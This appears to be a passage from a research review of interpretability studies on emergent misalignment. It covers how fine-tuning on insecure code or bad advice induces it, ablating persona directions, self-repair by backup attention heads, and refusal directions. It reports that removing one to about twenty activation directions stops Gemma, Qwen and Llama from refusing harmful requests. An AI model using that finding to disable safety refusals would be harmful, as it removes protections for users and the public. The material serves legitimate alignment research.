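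Li and colleagues attribute the effect of format to how close the training and test prompts are in the original model's activations. They averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts further away drew less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each, compared with −0.07 for the original models. This agrees with Askin and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour spreads to similar tasks.

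The distance may partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and they also leave more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues found no such pattern for insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

### Removing a direction from the model

These experiments change the training, but researchers can also ablate a direction in the activations of a model that is already misaligned. This direction is usually the average activation on the model's misaligned answers minus the average on its aligned ones. Some researchers call it a persona direction, on the theory that fine-tuning makes the model play a bad character it learned about in pretraining.

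Drake and Eberstadt tested this on Qwen2.5-32B after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction from a band of layers cut its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the model's own direction from every layer cut the rate to 3.1%, but also made the answers less coherent.

Projecting out a random direction is a weak control on its own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given activation, so projecting it out removes almost nothing and could hardly change behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt made the comparison much more informative by matching the size of the random change to the real one. However, their 800 answers per condition came from only eight questions and one fine-tuned model, so the fall from 21% to 10% is better evidence about that model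 than about fine-tuning on bad medical advice in general.

They also tested whether adding a direction could produce the behaviour. They took a direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. Over three seeds, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. The direction therefore has a small effect outside the model it came from.

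Removing a direction during training can have the opposite effect from removing it afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the persona direction. The push raised the model's misalignment rate from 24% to 50% on average over three seeds, while a random push of the same size left the rate at or below its usual level. They suggest that training compensated for the push by making the model rely more heavily on the direction. This cannot happen when the direction is ablated after training, so the two results are compatible. A developer who saw only the result of ablation after training might have adopted the push during training as a safety measure.

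### One direction or several

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that models misaligned by different datasets converge on a single direction. Their evidence included cosine similarities between directions that were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. If this were true of all emergent misalignment, ablating a direction taken from one misaligned model should also reduce misalignment in the others.

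Li and colleagues tried this across formats by fine-tuning one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, then removing each copy's direction from the medical copy. The table shows their results alongside those of Drake and Eberstadt, who also tried a direction derived from insecure code.

| Direction removed from a model trained on bad medical advice | Li and colleagues, Olmo | Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen |
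|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 21.4% |
| The model's own | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| From insecure code | 15.3% | No reduction |
| Random | None listed | About 22% |

Removing the direction from insecure code did not remove the misalignment in either model, and in Olmo it more than tripled it. That increase is hard to interpret because the two directions in Olmo had an average similarity of −0.04, so removing one should leave the other almost untouched and the misalignment unchanged. The direction from insecure code may help restrain misbehaviour in the medical model, or removing any component of that size may weaken the model's safety training without making its answers incoherent. Removing a random component of the same size would distinguish between these explanations, but Li and colleagues list no such control.

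The similarities depend on how researchers calculate them. Activations tend to vary much more along some directions than others, and this alone can make two directions look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally along every direction. The similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest remaining similarity between any two datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice, while directions from different training runs on insecure code still had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Li and colleagues compared directions without this correction and found a similarity close to zero for insecure code and medical advice. The two studies also used different models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

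Soligo and colleagues' claim still holds in a narrower form. Li and colleagues also found high similarities between the directions from medical and financial advice (0.77) and from medical advice and unpopular tastes (0.80), so datasets in a conversational format seem to produce similar directions, at least before whitening. Removing a model's own direction also reduced its misalignment in both of the newer studies. But a single direction for every dataset and format no longer looks tenable. Li and colleagues can claim that the direction depends on the training data, but not yet that the direction from insecure code specifically increases misalignment in a medical model.

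Researchers could test whether fine-tuned models share a misalignment direction by taking one from each of several models and removing each direction from every model, with a matched random control for each. If the models shared one direction, removing it would have the same effect whichever model it came from. If each model depended on its own direction, the results would show a strong interaction between the model the direction came from and the model it was removed from.

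The wider idea of a bad persona is also disputed. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with original models instructed to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with the instruction, and they conclude that fine-tuning doesn't just switch the model to an evil character. However, the correlations with the instruction varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the correlation was almost the same after fine-tuning (−0.65) as with the instruction (−0.66), so the test doesn't distinguish between the two accounts in that model.

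### Models that don't show the effect

The grid of directions would run into a practical problem because many models don't become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code, with two random seeds each, and scored 720 sentence completions from each fine-tuned model. They counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

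Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds. Three other models met it with one seed, and the remaining seven with neither. Larger models tended to show a bigger effect (correlation 0.67). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the 200 billion at which Schreiber and Goldstein began to see consistent results.

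The three inconsistent models may behave similarly with both seeds. For example, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without instruction training scored 1.34 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.29 points worse with the other. Only the second result was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be noise.

The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of each model saved during fine-tuning and selected the last one without significant misalignment. On average, the selected copies had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the selected copy was saved after 8 of 40 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for longer than the task needs. The result suggests that models learn the narrow skill before they become misaligned, but the selected copies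 may still be slightly misaligned, because a significance test can miss a small difference.

Ablation can't identify which components misalignment depends on if the model is rarely misaligned to begin with. Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, or about three times in 800. Removing every component responsible for those answers would lower the rate by at most 0.3 points, which 800 answers can't distinguish from no change. Because of this floor effect, they ran their ablation on the medical model instead. Having too few misaligned answers can also prevent researchers from finding a direction, because they need those answers to average. Drake and Eberstadt had to leave out one of the four seeds in the experiment that added a direction to another model, because it produced too few misaligned answers.

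If a model gives no misaligned answers, researchers can still test whether a direction is sufficient to produce them, because adding it can raise the rate, but they cannot test whether it is necessary, because removing it cannot lower a rate that is already zero.

A low misalignment rate also doesn't prove that a model is immune. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed under any of Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets, but LoRA could modify the attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 move information between tokens by a different mechanism, which the fine-tuning left unchanged, so the training may not have reached the parts that matter. The test questions can also miss the effect. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but the separate measure of discrimination rose by 0.18. A researcher using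 only the eight questions would have found no effect to investigate by ablation.

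## Attention heads that compensate for each other

Ablating a component can have almost no effect even when the model relies on it heavily, because other components compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Li and Janson, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues, also used. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The task tests grammar, not alignment, but researchers already know which attention heads perform it and which can compensate for them, so they can check whether a method for finding redundant components identifies the right ones.

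Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered the effect on this task in 2022, when they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output and other heads took over much of the copying. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when they removed whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on prompts about facts. They called it the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several families of models on ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted a single mechanism could explain it.

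Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by starting from a head's direct effect, which is the amount the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. Part of that restoration needs no other head or neuron, because the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the output. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including other evidence for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote. Removing a head leaves these neurons less to erase, so they cancel less of the correct token's logit.

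### Eleven heads in a 2×2 design

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed two groups of heads from GPT-2 small, separately and together: the three primary heads that copy the right name, and the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as their backups. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 2.57 in the intact model, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John".

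| | Backups on | Backups off | Effect of the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries on | 2.57 | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| Primaries off | 2.29 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Effect of the primaries | 0.28 | 1.00 | |

The direct effects of the three primary heads add up to 2.52, almost the whole margin, yet removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28. If the backup heads have already been removed, removing the primary heads lowers it by 1.00. The interaction is 0.28 − 1.00 = −0.72, and the negative sign indicates redundancy, as it did for the invented pair of redundant parts. Measured as damage, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72.

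Gong and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between the damage from removing all eleven heads together (1.30) and the sum of the damage from removing each head alone (0.67). The first is 1.9 times the second. The excess is 0.63 rather than 0.72 because this comparison also includes how the heads combine within each group. Removing the three primaries together does 0.02 less damage than the sum of their separate effects, and removing the eight backups together does 0.07 less. Subtracting both from 0.72 gives 0.63.

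Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did roughly as much damage as the sum of the single ablations, so losing many heads at once doesn't by itself explain the excess. There is also no floor effect, because the right name is still about 3.6 times as likely as the wrong one with all eleven heads removed. Half the margin therefore comes from routes that this design doesn't cover.

Heads other than the backups also compensate. When Gong and colleagues removed the primaries, the total direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads had on balance been pushing the model towards the wrong name before the ablation, but their total rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. Slightly more than half of the compensation among heads therefore came from heads not listed as backups.

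### Interactions of every order

Treating each group as a single factor hides what the individual heads do. Eleven heads have 2,048 combinations, and their effects may depend on one another in pairs, threes or larger sets. Write $d(M)$ for the damage from removing a set of components $M$, with no damage when nothing is removed. In this notation, the interaction of a pair is

$$I(a,b) = d(a,b) - d(a) - d(b)$$

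For three components, subtract the single effects and the three pairwise interactions from the joint damage. Writing out the pairwise interactions and collecting terms gives

$$I(a,b,c) = d(a,b,c) - d(a,b) - d(a,c) - d(b,c) + d(a) + d(b) + d(c).$$

The signs alternate with the size of the set, and the same pattern continues for larger sets. If $|T|$ is the number of components in $T$, then

$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, d(A), \qquad d(M) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I(T).$$

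The second equation splits any joint effect into single effects and interactions of every order. It holds because every term except $d(M)$ cancels. If a subset $A$ of $M$ leaves out $k$ of $M$'s components, $d(A)$ appears once for every set $T$ that contains $A$ and lies within $M$, with alternating signs. Its total coefficient is $(1-1)^k$, which is zero whenever $k$ is at least 1. The equation is an identity, so it holds regardless of how the network works.

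Higher-order interactions matter when several components can each sustain a behaviour. In the earlier example, any one of three components can sustain refusal alone. Only the three-way interaction is above zero when measured this way, so a researcher who ablated every pair would find no effect.

### Finding a dormant backup

A researcher who knows the primary heads may still not know the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each head in the intact model may be unable to reveal them. In their proof, $q$ is 1 when the primary heads are on and 0 when they are off, $b$ is the activation of a backup, and the strength of the right answer is

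$$q + (1-q)\,b.$$

With the primaries on, the formula multiplies the backup by zero, so neither removing the backup nor slightly changing its activation has any effect. The same is true of an irrelevant head, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. With the primaries off, the formula reduces to $b$, so removing the backup eliminates the answer, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

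Their method therefore ablates each candidate head twice, with the primaries in place and with the primaries removed, and measures how much its effect grows. If $S$ is the set of primaries and $u$ is a candidate, the growth in damage is

$$\big[d(S \cup \{u\}) - d(S)\big] - d(\{u\}) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}).$$

The decomposition explains the right-hand side. Interactions that don't involve $u$ cancel inside the square brackets, and subtracting $d(\{u\})$ removes the candidate's own effect. This leaves every interaction between the candidate and one or more primaries. With three primaries there are seven of these: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way. Measuring them separately would take all 16 combinations of the four heads, but measuring their sum takes only four: the intact model, the candidate off, the primaries off, and all four heads off. This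 is a 2×2 design in which the researcher switches the primaries on or off together.

Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in the sum, and the sum doesn't show which primary head a backup head replaces. But testing 141 candidates takes only 283 ablated or intact-model comparisons beyond the shared starting run, whereas GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible combinations.

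To avoid relying on the right answer, Gong and colleagues score the change in all the logits instead of the change in the margin. If $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is that token's probability in the intact model, the size of the change is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. This is a weighted variance, so adding the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, counts as no change. A head's score is the size of its effect without the primaries minus the size with them. Because the sizes are squared, the score is a pure measure of interaction only for a head that has no effect in the intact model.

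### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 candidate heads by several methods and checked how high each method placed the eight known backups. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
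| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the primaries | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the primaries' activity, no ablation | 0.93 |

The growth score clearly outperforms ablation in either state alone. A version that used only pairwise interactions scored 0.927, so higher-order interactions added little on this task. The ranking is still quite imprecise, since only four of its top eight heads are known backups.

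The last row weakens the case for ablating the primaries. Correlation, which picks heads whose output is strong on the same prompts as the primaries' output, identifies backups nearly as well as the growth score and requires only the intact model. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns measurements of one head at a time. Gong and colleagues reply that correlation selects the wrong heads to remove. When they removed its top eight heads along with the primaries, the margins differed by 1.79 logits on average from those after removing the known backups. The difference was 0.99 for the growth score and 1.24 for random heads, so the growth score was only moderately better than chance on that test.

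The test may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the primaries. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without ablation, choosing five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but have little direct effect in the intact model. On this list, the growth score reached an AUC of 0.983, while single ablation reached 0.444. Three of the five heads are also on the original list, so the two tests overlap.

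In the strongest control, Gong and colleagues replaced the primaries, the heads they had removed first, with wrong trios of heads. They searched 5,000 random trios and kept the 16 that best matched the real primaries in the damage they caused, the overall change in the output and their depth in the network. With these trios, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The growth score therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disturbed. It also depends on a researcher supplying the right primaries. One correct primary head was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered it to 0.74.

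To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the primaries and then held the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. Holding them there lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing the backups instead lowered it by 1.02, which suggests that around half of their importance comes from changing their output and the rest from what they were already contributing.

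The evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four groups of primary heads in GPT-2 small, each with three prompt formats. The growth score agreed with a similar freezing test in 11 of the 12 cases, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.12.

Gong and colleagues also tested eight models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on repeating a random sequence of tokens. Models do this largely through induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten more heads chosen by the growth score. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four plus ten random heads, by a factor of 6.70 on average across model families. But the factor for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, was 22, and without it the average is 3.55. The best gradient-based method,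 which doesn't remove the four strongest heads first, averaged 6.86. In three of the eight models, removing the heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than removing those chosen by the growth score.

That experiment also can't show that the ten extra heads are backups. It measures the total damage from removing all 14 heads, which also rises if the ten are important in their own right. Isolating the interaction would require the missing condition, in which the ten heads are removed and the induction heads are left in place.

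### Compensation as standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components already counteract the signal in the intact model, rather than lying dormant until they are needed. Ablating the source of the signal leaves them less to counteract, so the output recovers. For example, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10.h7) is known to lower the logit of whatever token the model currently favours. If an ablation makes the model favour "Mary" less, this head will suppress "Mary" less, and the result will look like self-repair.

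To test the account, they varied the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. Four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They set the core's activation to

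$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being judged. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the partner's activation.

Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose of $\lambda = 2(m-v)/\Delta$. Zero and mean ablation therefore also apply doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. The dose from mean ablation averages close to $\lambda = 0$, but it can be far larger for a pair of prompts with a small $\Delta$. On the name-completion task, mean-ablating one of the primary heads in GPT-2 small gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for another primary head. This helps explain why different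 ablation methods can give different results for the same component.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. Their law is that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

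The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the component's coupling to the core. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, so it acts as a counterweight. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, the component relays the signal.

A neuron in Mistral shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. Its constant is about −0.39 and its coupling about −0.40, so it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core is neutral. An ablation study would record this as a recovery of 0.40 logits, even though the neuron still pushes the model away from the right verdict.

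Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions that the core could influence, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. But to be counted, a direction only needed a slope that differed reliably from zero, so a curved response could also pass. The other 13 directions failed because their slopes were close to zero or narrowly missed significance, not because their responses were curved.

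In a separate test of whether the response follows a straight line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight lines' squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The response levelled off beyond −1. A straight line is therefore a good but inexact approximation over the normal range of activations.

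Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on name completion, with two of the three primary heads as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers of the published circuit, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10.h7 had the strongest coupling, at −0.89, and the next strongest was −0.13. The count of seven depends on the choice of reference, since all ten slopes were significant under another convention. One exception, L11.h10, had a curved response because it receives the signal largely through L10.h7. When they controlled L10.h7 along with the core, a straight line explained 97% of L11.h10's response, up from 41%.

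The third primary head, L10.h0, is also one of the seven counterweights. Gong and colleagues removed it as part of the main circuit, while Ahmad and colleagues observed it compensating for the other two primary heads. So whether a head counts as primary or backup depends partly on what the experimenter removes.

### A switch or a straight line

Backup heads that stay dormant until another head is ablated and heads that constantly oppose another head both produce an interaction. The table shows how much three hypothetical heads contribute to the margin as a signal from earlier heads weakens.

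| Kind of head | Signal intact | Signal halved | Signal removed | Interaction, as damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Backup that responds gradually | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Standing opponent | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

A 2×2 experiment gives the same interaction in all three cases. Its individual cells still identify the opponent, because removing that head from the intact model raises the margin. Distinguishing a switch from a gradual response requires at least one intermediate level of ablation, and preferably several, because two points fit either. With only three levels, an S-shaped response that reaches half its height at half the dose would look straight.

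Gong and colleagues ran such an experiment, scaling the output of the primary heads to five levels and measuring how much the margin fell when they also ablated a backup head.

| Share of the primaries' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Extra loss from ablating a random head | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.014 | −0.019 | −0.023 |

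The backups' importance rises in almost equal steps, with no sign of a switch, which supports Ahmad and colleagues on the shape of the response. But the average backup already helps a little when the primaries are intact, so it isn't an opponent in the ordinary sense. This is consistent with the linear law, because a counterweight's constant can be larger than the effect of its negative coupling. Such a head "opposes" the signal only in that it contributes less when the signal is strong.

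The two explanations may apply to different heads. The known backups resemble the gradual backup in the invented table, while L10.h7 resembles the standing opponent. This would fit the direct effects that Gong and colleagues measured. More than half of the compensation came from heads outside the list of backups, and those heads had negative direct effects before the ablation.

Studies disagree about at least one head, L10.h6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect triples, from 0.07 to 0.21, after they remove three primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable coupling in the same head, but they changed only two primary heads and measured the head's total effect instead of its direct effect, so both results could be correct.

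Both studies average over many prompts, which also makes the straight lines less conclusive. If a head switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt, and those doses were evenly spread, the average would still be a straight line. Plotting the response for individual prompts would help rule this out. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't exclude components that have almost no coupling in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

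The models' weights also provide evidence. The measured coupling tended to be stronger when the core's output aligned more closely with the weights through which a later direction receives its input, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation. It is weaker evidence against a switch, because a component that switches on when a signal disappears also needs weights that detect the signal.

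If compensation is gradual, researchers can weaken a component slightly, keeping activations within their normal range, and estimate what full removal would do. But if a backup component activates only past a threshold, a mild ablation will not reveal it.

### Removing every combination of unimportant parts

Self-repair also makes it harder to say that a component does not matter. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose a strict criterion for calling parts of a model unimportant for a given input. The output must stay the same when a researcher removes any combination of those parts, wholly or partly, not just all of them together.

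| Pair of parts | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | No change | No change | Output changes |
| Cancelling | Output changes | Output changes | No change |

One-at-a-time ablation would make both redundant parts look unimportant, and removing everything at once would do the same to two parts that cancel by pushing the output in opposite directions. The criterion prevents both mistakes, but it doesn't find backups. Suppose A is on the list of important parts and B is its redundant partner. While A stays in place, removing B in any combination doesn't change the output, so B still counts as unimportant, and a researcher has to remove A to discover B's role.

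Bushnaq and colleagues applied the criterion to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained a decomposition that splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and about 205 mattered for any one token. They couldn't test every combination of the rest, so they sampled some combinations at random and used an optimiser to search for the most harmful ones.

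Random partial removal raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The search did much more damage. The divergence between the original and altered predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition therefore doesn't fully meet the criterion, but they doubt that complete robustness is desirable. Their results also show that sampling combinations at random can miss harmful ones if they are rare.

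In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Aaron Mueller traces these difficulties to how most interpretability research defines a cause. That definition counts a component as a cause of a behaviour if the behaviour would have been different without it. When two components are each sufficient for the behaviour, removing either one leaves it intact, so neither counts as a cause. Mueller adds that this kind of dependence isn't always transitive. A second component may depend on the first, and the output on the second, but the output may stay the same without the first because another route compensates. A map of a network built from single interventions can therefore omit real causes and suggest that the output depends on a component when it doesn't.

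## Refusal spread over several directions in three model families

Researchers can find it harder to agree on what they are removing when they ablate a direction, because a direction is not a distinct piece of a network as an attention head is. Several directions can also contribute to one behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

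Later work has mostly found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found concept cones of such directions, each containing every combination of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. The cones had up to five dimensions, and directions sampled from inside them affected refusal. In the Qwen models, the weakest sampled directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

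### Two causes in one comparison

Researchers can find out what alignment training changed by running the same prompts through a model before and after that training and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows that the difference usually includes the effect of prompt formatting as well as training, because the aligned model normally receives each prompt inside a chat template, while the base model, which has had only pretraining, receives raw text.

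The comparison has three factors with two levels each: the model (base or aligned), the format (raw or template) and the prompts (200 harmful requests or 200 benign factual questions). Write $h$ for an activation, with $A$ or $B$ for the aligned or base model and $T$ or $R$ for template or raw text. The usual comparison changes both factors at once. Adding and subtracting $h_{BT}$, the base model's activation under the template, separates their effects:

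$$h_{AT} - h_{BR} = (h_{AT} - h_{BT}) + (h_{BT} - h_{BR})$$

The left bracket is the effect of training when both models have the template, and the right bracket is the effect of the template on the base model. Nakamura removes the formatting effect by giving both models the template.

What remains includes everything that training changed about the model's handling of any prompt, such as answering like an assistant instead of continuing the text. To isolate the part specific to safety, Nakamura subtracts the average shift on the benign questions. With $S$ for a safety prompt, $C$ for the control questions and a bar for an average,

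$$D = \big(h_{AT}^{S} - h_{BT}^{S}\big) - \big(\bar h_{AT}^{C} - \bar h_{BT}^{C}\big).$$

This is a difference-in-differences (the interaction between model and prompt type), except that it gives a vector for each safety prompt instead of a single number. It uses only the four cells that have the template. Repeating the calculation on raw text would show whether the safety-specific shift depends on the template (the three-way interaction), but Nakamura doesn't report this.

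The next table gives the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the shift's squared size on safety prompts, averaged over layers. I calculated most of these counts from Nakamura's figures, which are fractions of the total number of dimensions. The table also gives the cosine similarity between each shift's largest direction and the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds.

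| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions, usual comparison | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Directions, template on both | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Inflation in the usual comparison | 3.9-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Directions, difference-in-differences | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Cosine, usual comparison | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Cosine, template on both | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Cosine, difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

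Part of the inflation probably arises because Nakamura measured activations at the last token of the prompt. Under a template, that token is normally the same marker, while in raw text it is whatever word the prompt ends with. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that activations at the marker before the answer vary along only about 9 effective dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with more than 33 in both models at ordinary words in the prompt.

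The low counts in the second row are also weak evidence about safety, because they are low mainly due to one large shift, common to harmful and harmless prompts, that accounts for most of the total. When Nakamura subtracts the shift on control questions, the count returns to roughly the inflated level in Llama and rises above it in Gemma and Qwen. The template correction therefore matters for the overall effect of alignment training, but the safety-specific part does seem to be spread over dozens of directions.

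The rise in the cosine looks like strong confirmation of the refusal direction, but much of it is built in. Arditi and colleagues' direction is the aligned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Both terms also appear in the average of $D$:

$$r = \bar h_{AT}^{S} - \bar h_{AT}^{C}, \qquad \bar D = r - \big(\bar h_{BT}^{S} - \bar h_{BT}^{C}\big)$$

If the base model responded the same way on average to both sets of prompts, $\bar D$ and $r$ would be identical. A high cosine therefore mainly shows that the base model's own difference is small or lies along a similar line. Qwen's lower figure could mean that its base model already separated the two sets along another direction, or that $D$ varies more from prompt to prompt.

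Evidence from another model, OLMo-3, suggests that alignment training creates most of the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the finished model with the direction that the same contrast gives in the base model. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.155, about twice what a matched random comparison would give.

The control questions could also be better matched. The safety prompts are requests for help with harmful acts, while the controls are factual questions, so $D$ may include a difference in how the aligned model treats requests and questions. Harmless requests for help would be a closer control.

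### How many directions before refusal collapsed

Nakamura next used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the template-controlled shift by how much of the shift lay along each. Nakamura then removed the leading directions and measured refusals on 100 new harmful prompts.

| Directions removed | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
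| 1 | At most 1% | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | | 24% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | | 1% | 3% | 95% |

Stopping refusal required removing one direction from Gemma and about ten from Qwen. Llama still refused 10% of the prompts after twenty directions were removed, but its refusal rate fell to zero when Nakamura removed the same twenty over a wider range of layers. Removing random sets of three directions left the refusal rate at 99% in Gemma and 95% in Qwen.

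These random controls are fairly weak because Nakamura, unlike Drake and Eberstadt, didn't match their size to the real change. Fifty random directions out of Llama's 4,096 contain on average only about 1.2% of an activation's squared length. A tougher control would be to remove the leading directions of an irrelevant shift, such as the one between English and French prompts, which Nakamura had already measured in Llama and Gemma.

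The directions removed were also different from those that resembled the refusal direction. They came from the shift measured with the template on both models, and the largest part of that shift is common to all prompts. Gemma may have stopped refusing because it lost something specific to refusal, or because it stopped behaving like an assistant at all. Nakamura doesn't report how the altered models answered harmless questions, which would help to tell these two explanations apart.

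Nakamura counted refusals by matching 15 keywords, so an incoherent answer would count as compliance. Nakamura also checked 150 of Llama's answers with a language model judge, but none came from the conditions where refusal collapsed. The paper reports 100% agreement, but it also describes seven answers that the judge counted as compliance even though they contained a refusal keyword. If those were among the 150, agreement was at most 95%.

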